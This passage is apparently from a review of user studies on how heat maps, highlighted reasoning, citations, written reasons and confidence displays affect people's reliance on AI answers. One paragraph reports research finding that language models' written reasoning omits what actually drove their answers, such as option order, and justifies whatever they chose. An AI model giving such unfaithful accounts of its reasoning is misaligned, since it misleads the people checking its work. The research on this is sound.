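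Heat maps can also fail when the user does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to depend on planted signals, including a visible tag and a blurred background. Heat maps could help someone who already suspected the signal but were ineffective for someone who did not, especially if the signal was a blur. Some maps also made a model appear to depend on a planted signal when it did not. The filter in Jabbour and colleagues' COPD model is similarly hard to see.

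In contrast, the heat maps of the supposed pneumonia model marked bones, as they should for a model that was actually predicting age. The problem there was more likely how clinicians used the maps than the method that produced them.

### Tasks about the AI and tasks about the image

Whether a heat map helps depends on the person's task. Müller reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications and separated AI-focused tasks from image-focused ones. In an AI-focused task, the person answers a question about the model, such as what it will predict, whether its prediction is right or whether it has a bias. Heat maps helped less often in image-focused tasks, where the person and the AI decide together what an image shows, as in diagnosis.

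In AI-focused tasks, heat maps usually helped only when the AI was wrong, while in image-focused tasks they usually helped only when it was right.

Both results make sense if a heat map is mainly a guide to the evidence for the AI's answer. Suppose people have to guess how a network will label a photograph of a lighthouse. If the network is right, they can guess correctly by naming the object themselves, so a heat map adds little. If the network labels it a church, they would probably guess wrong without help, but colour over a cross-shaped window frame could lead them to the network's answer.

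When a doctor is looking for a small tumour that the AI has found, the heat map draws her eye to the right place. But if the AI has mistaken a blood vessel for a tumour, the map draws her eye to the vessel, which may look suspicious to her too. The same evidence that would help her predict the AI's answer then supports a wrong diagnosis.

Not all the studies fit the pattern. Müller notes that in a 2019 experiment by Sayres and colleagues, heat maps improved performance on some images and harmed it on others. The review set no minimum standard for study quality, so it counts small and poorly controlled experiments alongside better ones. It also excluded studies that used simulated AI, such as the comparison of boxes with example images.

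The choice of heat-map method and other features of the explanation had surprisingly little effect on people's performance. A more faithful method is still useful, because a map that does not depend on the model cannot reveal a flaw in it. But a better method would not change what a clinician has to do when the AI is wrong. To benefit from a map that highlights the collarbones, she first has to recognise that the model has used the wrong evidence, which is an AI-focused task. Then, as Fok and Weld point out about strange highlights in general, she has to solve the original problem herself.

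## Highlighted facts in language model answers

A language model's written answer can be easier to check than a diagnosis from an X-ray, because the model can set out its reasoning and point to the facts behind it. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduced Highlighted Chain of Thought, a method that colours those facts in both the question and the answer. Students who saw the colours checked answers faster but also accepted many more of the wrong ones.

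### Tags written by the model

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. With Highlighted Chain of Thought (HoT), the model first repeats the question with numbered tags around the key facts. It then writes its reasoning, with matching tags around the phrases that refer to those facts. The interface displays the tagged text as coloured highlights. For example, if a festival costs ¥420 in the question and the model calculates a fifth of ¥420 in its reasoning, the reader sees both figures highlighted.

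LIME and SHAP calculate importance scores by changing the input and recording how the output changes. In HoT, the model writes the tags as part of its text, without any such measurement. It learns where to put them from eight worked examples in the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues tagged 15 examples by hand, then had GPT-4o use them to produce eight more for each set of questions. Their rule was to tag a phrase if the question could not be answered without it. This resembles an erasure test, but it concerns what the question requires rather than what a model uses to answer it. The model therefore presents a highlighted fact as important, but it may have relied on something else.

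Models' explanations sometimes omit what drove their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes research by Turpin and colleagues in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions reduced models' accuracy by up to 36 percent. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the order and justified whichever option they had chosen. With HoT, such a model could highlight sensible facts from the question even if an option's position had determined its answer.

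Writing the tags does affect the answers. Nguyen and colleagues tested two versions of Gemini 1.5, two of Llama 3.1, and GPT-4o, all from 2024. On most kinds of task, HoT raised accuracy by an average of 2 to 3 percentage points over an ordinary chain of thought. The gain was 11 points on altered puzzles and maths problems with unusual conditions, where models often overlook a detail.

These gains don't establish that the tags are faithful, because a model can benefit from writing tags that don't accurately record how it reached its answer. Part of the improvement came from repeating the question. When the researchers moved the tags in the example answers to random phrases, accuracy fell by 2.1 points but was still 1.2 points higher than without HoT. The models may have ignored the random placement and tagged sensible phrases anyway, so this result doesn't prove that the position of the tags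 is unimportant.

### The same answers with and without colour

For the user study, Nguyen and colleagues chose 120 HoT answers from several models. Half were to arithmetic word problems and half to questions about a short passage, with 30 correct and 30 wrong answers in each half. They then made a plain copy of every answer by removing the tags. Both versions had the same wording, so the comparison isolates the effect of the colours.

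The researchers randomly assigned 63 undergraduate and graduate students to see only highlighted answers or only plain ones. Each student judged whether ten answers were correct, with up to two minutes per answer and no scratch paper or outside help. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the reported figures.

| | Plain text | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.38 s | 47.26 s |
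| Correct answers judged correct | 78.82% | 84.48% |
| Wrong answers judged wrong | 72.21% | 54.83% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 27.79% | 45.17% |
| Discrimination | 51.0 points | 39.3 points |

Highlights reduced checking time by 24 percent. They also raised students' acceptance of wrong answers by 17.4 percentage points, but of correct answers by only 5.7. The students with highlights were therefore worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. With equal numbers of each, these figures imply that overall accuracy fell from 75.5 to 69.7 percent.

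### When highlights raise average accuracy

Most models are right more than half the time on the questions people give them, so the balance of gains and losses would be different in practice. If p is the share of answers that are correct, highlights improve average accuracy by 5.66p points and reduce it by 17.38(1 − p) points. The two effects cancel when

*5.66p = 17.38(1 − p)*

which gives p = 0.754. On these estimates, highlights improve average accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75 percent of the time.

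Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time and a person checks 1,000 of its answers. With plain text, she would reject about 191 of the 900 correct answers and accept 28 of the 100 wrong ones. With highlights, she would reject 140 correct answers and accept 45 wrong ones. She would make 34 fewer mistakes in total, rejecting 51 fewer correct answers but accepting 17 more wrong ones. Among the answers she accepts, the share that is wrong would rise from 3.8 to 5.6 percent.

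Average accuracy is a poor measure of success here. A user who accepted all 1,000 answers unread would be right 90 percent of the time, compared with about 82 percent if she checked them with highlights and 78 percent if she checked them without. Based on the study's figures, checking with highlights is more accurate than both alternatives only when the model is right between about 75 and 78 percent of the time.

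People usually check answers to catch the wrong ones, so accepting a wrong answer may be much worse than rejecting a correct one. If it is five times as bad, highlights reduce the total harm only when the model is correct more than about 94 percent of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues themselves estimated that highlights would improve users' accuracy by an average of 3.33 points across 17 sets of test questions. They used the same formula, but gave each version its own model accuracy. The highlighted answers came from a model using HoT, while the plain answers came from the same model using an ordinary chain of thought, which was usually less accurate.

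On the AQUA algebra questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 81.4 percent of the time with an ordinary chain of thought and 96.1 percent with HoT. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that users' accuracy would rise from 77.6 to 83.3 percent with HoT. The colours would add only 1.4 points if the model's accuracy were 81.4 percent in both versions, but 4.8 points if it were 96.1 percent in both, because there would be fewer wrong answers for the colours to make convincing.

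Their method is reasonable for a developer deciding whether to adopt HoT as a whole. It is less useful for deciding whether to show the colours, since a developer could have the model write the tags and then hide them from the user.

The average also includes a set of questions, SpartQA, on which HoT would lower users' estimated accuracy for all five models. SpartQA tests reasoning about the positions of objects. HoT made every model more accurate on it, but they were still right only 59 to 72 percent of the time. The 17 sets also exclude some of the hardest questions in the paper, including graduate-level science questions on which Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 38 percent of the time. At that level of accuracy, the colours would lower users' accuracy by about 8.5 points.

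All of these estimates assume that people would check other kinds of answer as well as they checked the two kinds in the study.

### What a matching colour confirms

Nguyen and colleagues give examples of wrong answers that students accepted. In one, a passage describes an American football match in which Garrett Hartley kicked field goals of 46, 19 and 37 yards in the fourth quarter. The model did not highlight the 37-yard kick and answered that he had kicked two field goals. A student who followed the highlights would find the two kicks that the model counted but could miss the third, which she needed to see that the answer was wrong.

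Another answer highlighted the right facts but left out a step in the reasoning. In the question, Arash has ¥90 towards a music festival that costs ¥420, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model calculated the club's share as ¥84 but did not subtract it, and answered that Arash still needed ¥330 instead of ¥246. The figures taken from the question were all correct, so checking them against the question would not reveal the missing step.

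In a third example, the model multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. The product does not appear in the question, so colour could not link it to any text there.

Matching colours let a reader verify that a figure came from the question, but she still has to check the arithmetic and look for facts the model left out, so in Fok and Weld's terms the colours do not let her verify the answer. Students with highlights finished sooner and accepted more wrong answers, as they would if they treated the first check as a substitute for the others. The examples alone cannot prove this explanation, because students without highlights also accepted more than a quarter of the wrong answers.

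### How firm the result is

The students' scores varied widely. On wrong answers, the average score was 54.83 percent with highlights (standard deviation 30.13 points) and 72.21 percent with plain text (standard deviation 21.99 points). Each student judged only about five wrong answers, so one judgement could change a score by roughly 20 points.

A rough calculation, assuming the two groups were about equal in size, gives a loss of 4 to 31 points on wrong answers and anything from a 7-point loss to an 18-point gain on correct answers. The increase in accepted errors is therefore fairly well supported, but the benefit on correct answers is uncertain. If there is no benefit, highlights would lower average accuracy no matter how often the model was right, so the 75 percent threshold is best treated as an illustration.

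The time limit may also have exaggerated both differences. When a student took more than two minutes, Nguyen and colleagues recorded that the student had judged the answer "incorrect". Students with plain text were slower and probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised their accuracy on wrong answers and lowered it on correct ones.

Suppose time-outs were 10 percentage points more common with plain text, and half of the additional students who timed out would otherwise have accepted the answer. The rule would then account for 5 points of each difference, which is most of the gain on correct answers but less than a third of the loss on wrong ones. Discrimination would not change, because the rule would lower acceptance of correct and wrong answers equally.

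The participants were students with no personal stake in the answers, and newer models have replaced those in the study. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes on school arithmetic, which favours highlights when they are judged by average accuracy. But its remaining mistakes could be harder to spot, and the study cannot show how people would handle them.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly. The closest follow-up, which shares an author with HoT, seems to have had the opposite result. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked solutions to school maths problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had prepared the solutions for display. Some students saw plain text, while others saw an interactive version that gave each quantity its own colour, summarised the problem beside the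 solution and revealed one step at a time. Students judged 80.6 percent of solutions correctly with the interactive version and 73.5 percent with plain text (p = 0.047).

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected all ten would have scored 90 percent, better than either group. The higher score could therefore come from greater suspicion. But students also had to identify the faulty step, and they did so 79.3 percent of the time with the interactive version and 66.1 percent with plain text, an improvement that rejecting every solution could not produce.

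The two experiments are compatible. A student who sees one step at a time has to consider each step, and Zhou and colleagues set no time limit. The colours may have contributed nothing, or done some harm that the other features outweighed. The paper's statistics also need correction, because the overall test results for accuracy, error location and time are identical, which is very unlikely for three different measures.

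### Passages and explanations beside an answer

HoT highlights facts in a question that the reader can already see. When an AI answers from a long document, the reader first has to find the relevant part. A tool can show a passage from the document or have a model explain why the answer is right.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared these options with giving people the whole document. The 162 participants checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. The answers came from GPT-OSS:20B, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, which the researchers also told to invent plausible wrong answers. About 30 percent of the answers participants saw were wrong.

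One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, chosen by a standard search formula, and the third had an explanation written by the same model. The last two rows of the table are calculated assuming that exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
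| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | About 26% | About 19% | About 60% |
| Discrimination | About 65 points | About 65 points | About 39 points |

Participants who saw the paragraphs were faster than those who saw the full article and about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants who saw the model's explanation were faster still, but they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08), so a developer who measured only speed and accuracy could easily have chosen to show the explanation.

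The instructions gave participants a reason to rely on the explanations by telling them that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. In fact, the researchers had asked the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. Participants in this group also had no access to the article, so they could not check the explanations against it. A tool that described its explanations honestly and linked to the source might cause less overreliance.

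Some answers, such as a list of threats to an animal, drew on several parts of an article. Participants judged these answers most accurately with the full text, although its advantage over the three paragraphs was not significant. Participants given the three paragraphs tended to reject too many of these answers, perhaps because part of the evidence was missing.

Many AI tools provide only a link to the source. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested clickable links in a controlled experiment. According to *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), sources reduced reliance on wrong answers in that experiment, while written explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. A link can only help in this way if people open it, and *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* cites an earlier study in which participants rarely did.

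People may also take the presence of a link as a sign of quality. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants rated answers with one citation as more trustworthy than answers with none, but rated answers with five citations no higher than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, so at least some of them noticed the difference. These trust ratings do not show how many wrong answers people would have accepted.

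### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A citation can mislead even an expert who reads it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology with an assistant called CORA. It searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then uses a language model, here Llama 4 Scout, to write an answer with citations. The physicians first answered each multiple-choice question alone. They then read CORA's answer and sources, marked whether each source supported the answer, and made a final choice.

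Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 of their own mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. As in the calculation for HoT, average accuracy clearly improved, but the average does not show the new errors.

Both changes were much more common when a citation seemed supportive. When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician adopted CORA's answer in 93 of 121 cases with a seemingly supportive citation (77 percent) and in 17 of 50 cases without one (34 percent). When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases with a seemingly supportive citation (35 percent) and in 23 of 25 cases without one (92 percent).

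Giving weight to the citations was sensible. Judged by the majority opinion of three physicians, CORA was right on 92.9 percent of questions when at least one source supported its answer and on 65.8 percent when none did. A physician who follows supported answers will therefore usually be right, but will have little protection when a source appears to support a mistake.

The comparison does not prove that the citations caused the errors. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more willing to see support in its sources. Every physician saw citations, so the experiment also did not measure how many wrong answers they would have accepted without them. The figures for wrong advice are based on 48 cases.

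### Marking the exact evidence

Highlighting text within a source could make it easier to see whether a passage supports an answer. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people judged how useful different source passages were for checking a model's answers. Long passages were hard to use, and one participant said it would help to highlight sentences and show which part of the answer each one supported.

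Language models are often imprecise when they choose those sentences themselves, and can highlight the wrong part of a relevant document. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) tested whether models could cite both the right document and the exact words that supported an answer. In one comparison with the model Qwen, a method that matched citations to the closest passages raised the score for exact wording from 6 to 24 out of 100, but the score for finding the right document fell from 58 to 49.

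Software can instead choose which words to highlight by comparing the answer with its source. SCILIRE, a tool described in *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026), retrieves three paragraphs from the source and bolds words that align with the answer. These highlights do not depend on the model's account of its own reasoning. But a passage can share words with an answer without supporting it. For example, a sentence saying that a drug did not reduce pain shares most of its words with the claim that the drug reduced pain.

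Readers may find evidence persuasive when its keywords match the question and answer. One participant in the study of source passages said that such evidence "feels more trustworthy". González and colleagues found in 2021 that people accepted wrong answers when the evidence repeated words from the question.

Another approach is to mark claims that lack support. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes an interface that divides a summary into separate claims, highlights the evidence for each, and labels that evidence as supporting, contradicting or insufficient. A language model assigns the labels, but users can read the evidence and overrule the model. In a user study, participants checked summaries better with this interface than with a simpler one. The interface also arranged the material spatially, so the highlights may not have caused the improvement.

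PaperTrail, built by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, also marks claims in the source that the AI left out. In principle, this could expose a mistake like the missing field goal. Twenty-six researchers used it to edit AI-written text about scientific papers, and did a similar task with ordinary citations. They trusted the AI significantly less with PaperTrail, but did not change significantly more of its text.

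Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to the effort of using the marks, since participants had limited time and found the extra information cluttered the screen. However, the amount of editing is an indirect measure of reliance, because a researcher who checks every claim and finds most of them sound will also change little.

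## Charts, written reasons and uncertainty marks compared with importance highlights

Highlights seldom help people catch an AI's mistakes, so a different display might work better. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, tested bar charts, written descriptions and coloured data. People with charts or text were more willing to drop their own answer for the AI's, even when their own was right.

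### Four ways to explain a prediction about a student

The 283 participants predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they read a table of grades, credits, family background and debts, and made a first prediction. They then saw the AI's recommendation, which was right for 11 of the 15, and made a final prediction. They did not learn whether they were right.

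One group saw only the recommendation. The other three also saw how much each item counted toward it, shown as red and green highlights on the table, a bar chart or a written description. The figures below compare these three groups with the recommendation-only group.

| Explanation | Participants | Time on the final choice | Odds of switching to the AI's answer (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
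| Highlights | 74 | 1.9 times as long | 1.5 times (0.6 to 3.4) |
| Bar chart | 63 | 3.2 times as long | 4.9 times (1.2 to 20.7) |
| Written description | 74 | 4.0 times as long | 6.5 times (2.0 to 21.7) |

The last column covers only cases in which the AI disagreed with the person's first choice. If 36 percent of people switched without an explanation, odds 6.5 times as high would mean that about 79 percent switched with the text, which is about twice as many people, not 6.5 times as many. The intervals are very wide, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

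Text takes longer to read than a coloured table, so the extra time does not necessarily mean that participants thought more carefully. In 45 percent of all cases, they spent less than five seconds on the final choice. In the second of two rounds of data collection, the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling participants to pick the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent missed the hidden instruction.

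These people were not simply careless. Final choices made in less than two seconds were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people lingered over difficult cases. The hidden instruction also came with an easy case in which the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Participants generally spent about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them. That is a sensible way to save effort, but it gives an explanation little chance of exposing a mistake that the person and the AI share.

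When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48 percent of the time if it was right and 34 percent of the time if it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5 percent on first choices to 72.3 percent on final ones, about the same as the AI's 73 percent. They were less likely to switch if they had spent longer on their first choice. Similarly, people reading mammograms may have become attached to their first reading when the box appeared late.

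The written description was most persuasive for people with no experience of AI. They switched in 77 percent of cases when the AI was right and 73 percent when it was wrong, so the text hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. People with AI experience switched in 51 percent of cases when it was right and 37 percent when it was wrong. With bar charts, these experienced participants switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong (59 percent) than when it was right (53 percent). Spillner and colleagues did not test these differences and describe the whole analysis as exploratory.

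A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the formats were tested in different rounds. The groups with highlights and with no explanation were in the first round, in which the researchers scripted the AI's recommendations and worked out the importance of each item afterwards. The groups with charts and text were in the second round, which used a trained classifier and SHAP scores. The charts and text may therefore have been more persuasive because of the scores behind them, or because the AI in the second round made different mistakes. Even if bars prevent some misreading of importance, a reader who understands exactly which grades counted towards "drop out" still has to judge whether the student will drop out.

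### Written reasons for judging a tutor's praise

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares highlights and text more fairly, because every participant used all the displays and the same model produced them. The 95 participants, 47 of them trained tutors, read praise that tutors had written for a student who had solved a maths problem. They judged whether the praise was effective, meaning that it was specific and credited the student's effort rather than ability.

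GPT-4 labelled each piece of praise as effective or not. Depending on the condition, it also gave a written reason, highlighted the parts it identified as good praise, or both. As with Highlighted Chain of Thought, the model generated the highlights as it wrote, so they are not measured importance scores.

Participants judged 20 pieces of praise in each condition, and GPT-4 labeled 16 of them correctly. The table combines the tutors and the other participants, using the averages for each group. The column for people without AI shows how often their answers matched GPT-4's labels, which they never saw.

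| | No AI | Label only | Label and highlights | Label and written reason | Label and both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.5% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.7% | 74.9% |
| Answers matching right labels | 76.3% | 83.0% | 85.0% | 86.5% | 87.9% |
| Answers matching wrong labels | 52.6% | 70.8% | 72.4% | 77.4% | 77.9% |
| Discrimination | 24 points | 12 points | 13 points | 9 points | 10 points |

Written reasons made people accept significantly more of the wrong labels and reject significantly fewer of the right ones (p = 0.004 for each). Highlights did not significantly change either rate (p = 0.48 and p = 0.13). Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and every group did worse than GPT-4 alone, which was right 80 percent of the time.

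Most of the harm came from GPT-4's label rather than the written reason. Without AI help, people made the same mistake as GPT-4 on about half of the cases it got wrong. Seeing the label raised that share by 18 percentage points, and adding a written reason raised it by another 7.

The highlights may have had little effect on overreliance because GPT-4 often had nothing to highlight when it was wrong. In three of its four mistakes in each condition, it labeled good praise ineffective, and it highlighted only what it classified as good. But it could still give a written reason for those labels, such as the praise being too vague. With only four wrong labels per condition, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect of highlights.

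Highlights slowed people down here, although they usually speed up reading. Participants took 6 to 7 seconds with the label alone, 10 to 12 with a written reason and 11 to 13 with highlights. The praise was too short for highlights to save much reading, and people had to work out what the marked phrases meant.

With highlights, the tutors were less accurate than the other participants despite their training, at 71 percent against 76. They accepted fewer wrong labels (65 percent against 79) but rejected more right ones (20 percent against 10). Their discrimination was slightly higher, at 14 points against 11, but their accuracy was lower because most of the labels were right.

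### Preferences in fake-review detection

People often like written reasons much more than highlights. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) showed 166 online shoppers six product reviews, each labeled "fake" or "genuine" and explained with both highlights and written reasons. The highlights came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward from a network's output through its layers to estimate how much each word contributed. ChatGPT 5.0 wrote the reasons.

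Participants compared highlights with text on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (text much better). The averages favoured text on all six qualities, from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction. Ratings of every quality except mental effort were closely correlated, so these are not six independent findings. The estimated correlation between satisfaction and understandability, for example, was 0.99.

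Most of the written comments on highlighting were negative. Participants described the marks as confusing or arbitrary, though a few liked that they could read them quickly. One asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". Others wanted fewer highlighted words, or a short text combined with a few highlights.

The request for a note is reasonable, because fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary. A shopper who sees "great" in red cannot tell whether the word itself is suspicious or only because the review repeats it without giving details. A note could give the reason, but nobody tested whether it would help shoppers spot a wrong label.

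The presentation also put the highlights at a disadvantage. In the published example, the highlighted copy of the review has lost its capital letters and punctuation, and line breaks split some of its words. The text explanation is a neat list of reasons. Naveed and colleagues based its design on how ten people had explained their own judgements in interviews, and instructed ChatGPT to make it convincing.

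A convincing reason can still be a poor one. In the example, the reviewer claimed to have bought a toy for a daughter's Christmas present and again for a son's birthday. ChatGPT called this a contradiction that made the story unbelievable, although a parent of two children could easily have done both. The review was fake, so the weak argument supported a correct label. ChatGPT had classified all the reviews correctly, and participants only rated the explanations, so the experiment could not measure how many wrong labels people would accept because of such arguments. The tutoring results suggest that people could accept more wrong labels with such arguments than with highlights.

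### Similar examples with known answers

Some displays show people where the AI has failed before, which highlights and written reasons do not. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* compared feature importance with two examples from the AI's training data that most resembled the current case, each shown with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

The study had 26 participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning. Half read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, and the other half judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI in each task was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. Participants saw feature importance as LIME highlights on up to ten words in the biography task and as a bar chart of LIME scores in the income task.

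Participants judged 16 cases alone and then again with the AI, seeing each kind of explanation for eight cases. The AI was right in five of the eight cases in each set. The table shows the share of correct answers, calculated from the reported counts, before and after people saw the AI's advice.

| | AI right: alone → with AI | AI wrong: alone → with AI | All cases with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, highlighted words | 72% → 89% | 44% → 23% | 64% |
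| Biographies, similar examples | 63% → 85% | 51% → 49% | 71% |
| Incomes, bar chart | 74% → 86% | 36% → 18% | 61% |
| Incomes, similar examples | 72% → 91% | 46% → 38% | 71% |

Highlighted words and bar charts halved people's accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong. With similar examples, accuracy on these cases fell much less, and people still gained when the AI was right. People who saw similar examples were 71 percent accurate overall, compared with 62.5 percent for the AI and 60 to 61 percent for people without help.

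Participants thought aloud as they worked, and some described how highlights changed their reading. One said the display led them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more. Another felt the highlights made them "think less". The examples were separate from the biography, so people could form their own opinion before looking at the examples. People could also learn from the examples. One participant noticed that both examples of professors mentioned sophisticated art venues, as the current biography did, and correctly rejected the AI's answer of "teacher".

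The examples also had an unfair advantage over highlights because they included the true answers, which were new information. Someone who copied the answer of the most similar example would have been right 63 percent of the time on incomes and 60 percent on biographies. That is no better than the AI, so people must have combined the sources to reach 71 percent. The experiment does not show how well highlights would do if people were given the same information alongside them.

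Examples without that information may not help in the same way. When an AI's advice on chest X-rays was right, physicians did worse with typical images of the disease than with boxes. The evidence for examples with known answers is limited. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations with each display, and the researchers ask readers to treat the statistics as exploratory. They also cite an earlier study by Wang and Yin in which examples did worse than feature importance.

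### Confidence values and highlighted sentences

A simpler way to warn people about mistakes is to tell them how confident the AI is. *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2021) compared confidence values with highlighted sentences. In the experiment, 200 crowdworkers read film plot summaries and decided whether each film belonged to all of the two or three genres an AI had assigned to it.

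The AI used a separate logistic regression model for each genre. When a participant clicked on a genre, the display coloured the sentences that supported it. To score a sentence, the researchers ran the genre's model on that sentence alone. If p is the resulting probability that the sentence belongs to the genre, then

*Score = max(0, p − 0.5) / 0.5*

A sentence with a probability of 0.8 would score 0.6. Any sentence at or below 0.5 would score 0 and stay uncoloured, so the display never showed evidence against a genre.

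Each participant judged ten films with each display. All the genres were right for five of the films, and at least one was wrong for the other five. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the reported figures.

| | Genres only | Confidence values | Highlighted sentences | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.7% | 57.7% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Right predictions accepted | 81% | 82% | 80% | 83% |
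| Wrong predictions accepted | 66% | 67% | 59% | 59% |
| Discrimination | 15 points | 15 points | 21 points | 24 points |

Highlighting sentences reduced overreliance, but showing confidence values alone did not. With highlights, people agreed with the AI significantly less often, almost entirely because they rejected more of its wrong predictions. The effect of highlighting on accuracy was too small to be statistically significant on its own, but people who saw both highlights and confidence values were significantly more accurate than people who saw only confidence values.

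This result is the opposite of the one for biographies, where highlights increased overreliance. One reason may be that each click showed the evidence for a particular claim. A participant who clicked on "horror" and saw only a faintly coloured sentence about a dark house had good reason to reject the genre. If a film needed three genres, one unsupported genre was enough to reject the whole prediction. The highlights let people partly verify the answer, and coloured words in a biography seldom allow this. Participants also kept the highlights on about 60 percent of the time.

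The confidence values may have failed because people had to combine them. If an AI gives three genres a confidence of 80 percent each, and its mistakes on them are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. Three long bars look reassuring even though the complete prediction is about as likely to be wrong as right, so a single figure of 51 percent would have warned people more clearly.

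Two years later, the same researchers found a weaker effect on a harder task. In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2023), 30 people judged whether an AI had assigned medical articles to the right topics. Half of the AI's assignments were wrong. Participants judged 12 articles with no explanation and 12 with both confidence values and highlighted sentences.

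Accuracy did not differ significantly, at 60 percent without explanations and 63 percent with them. The reported figures imply that people accepted 48 percent of wrong topics without explanations and 46 percent with them. But with explanations, their confidence in their decisions rose from 3.7 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale, and they took 15 seconds longer per article.

In interviews afterwards, people said they used the highlights both to question the AI and to confirm what they already believed. Some accepted a wrong topic because they saw a high confidence value and relevant keywords in the highlighted sentences, though in some abstracts those keywords appeared only in a sentence about future research. Others skipped the uncoloured sentences and missed important information in them. Because the confidence values and highlights always appeared together, the experiment cannot show which caused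 the mistakes.

Even a good confidence value can mislead someone who doesn't know how to read it. The AI assigned a topic whenever its confidence was above 50 percent, so a value just over 50 meant near-total uncertainty. Some participants read this as "somewhat confident". Others stopped using the highlights when confidence was low, although the coloured sentences could still have been the most relevant in the article.

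### Colour that marks doubt

An uncertainty highlight colours the particular words in the AI's output that may be wrong, whereas an importance highlight usually colours parts of the input. The two can look identical, even though a reader should check an uncertain figure but may treat an important one as support for the answer.

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) tested uncertainty highlights in search answers. In the first experiment, people researched and compared products using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on a large language model. The language model tool made people faster. Their decisions were about as accurate when its information was reliable, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

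In a second experiment, some users of the language model also saw colours marking information that might be wrong. These users noticed errors much more often and made more accurate decisions, while most other measures hardly changed. A warning suits this task because a shopper who doubts a figure can look it up again. Unlike an importance highlight, a warning also gives the shopper no reason to believe the figure.

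These benefits depend on the colours marking the errors, and colours based on a model's own probabilities may not do so. A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Tokens with a low probability are easy to colour, but they may be correct, because a low probability means only that the model could well have written something else.

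Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this difference in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*. Thirty programmers worked with AI-completed code without highlights, with highlights on the tokens the model had been least likely to generate, and with highlights on the tokens a separate model predicted a programmer was most likely to edit.

Highlighting code that programmers were likely to edit helped them finish faster and make more targeted changes, and they preferred these highlights. Highlighting tokens with a low generation probability was no better than showing the code without highlights.

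Highlights based on generation probability can mark different code from highlights based on programmers' corrections. In an invented example, an AI writes a program to add up all prices of £10 or less. It names a variable "total", with a probability of only 30 percent because "sum" and "result" would have worked as well. It then writes "<" where the task needs "<=", with a probability of 90 percent, so the program leaves out items that cost exactly £10. Highlights based on generation probability would mark the harmless name but not the mistake. A model trained on programmers' corrections might mark the comparison instead, because people often have to fix that kind of mistake.

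Programmers edit code for style as well as correctness, and they don't fix bugs they fail to notice. A model trained to predict their edits could therefore highlight an unpopular variable name and miss a subtle security flaw that the programmers also missed. For high-risk code, test results or known vulnerabilities might be a better basis for highlighting.

### Mistakes that carry no warning

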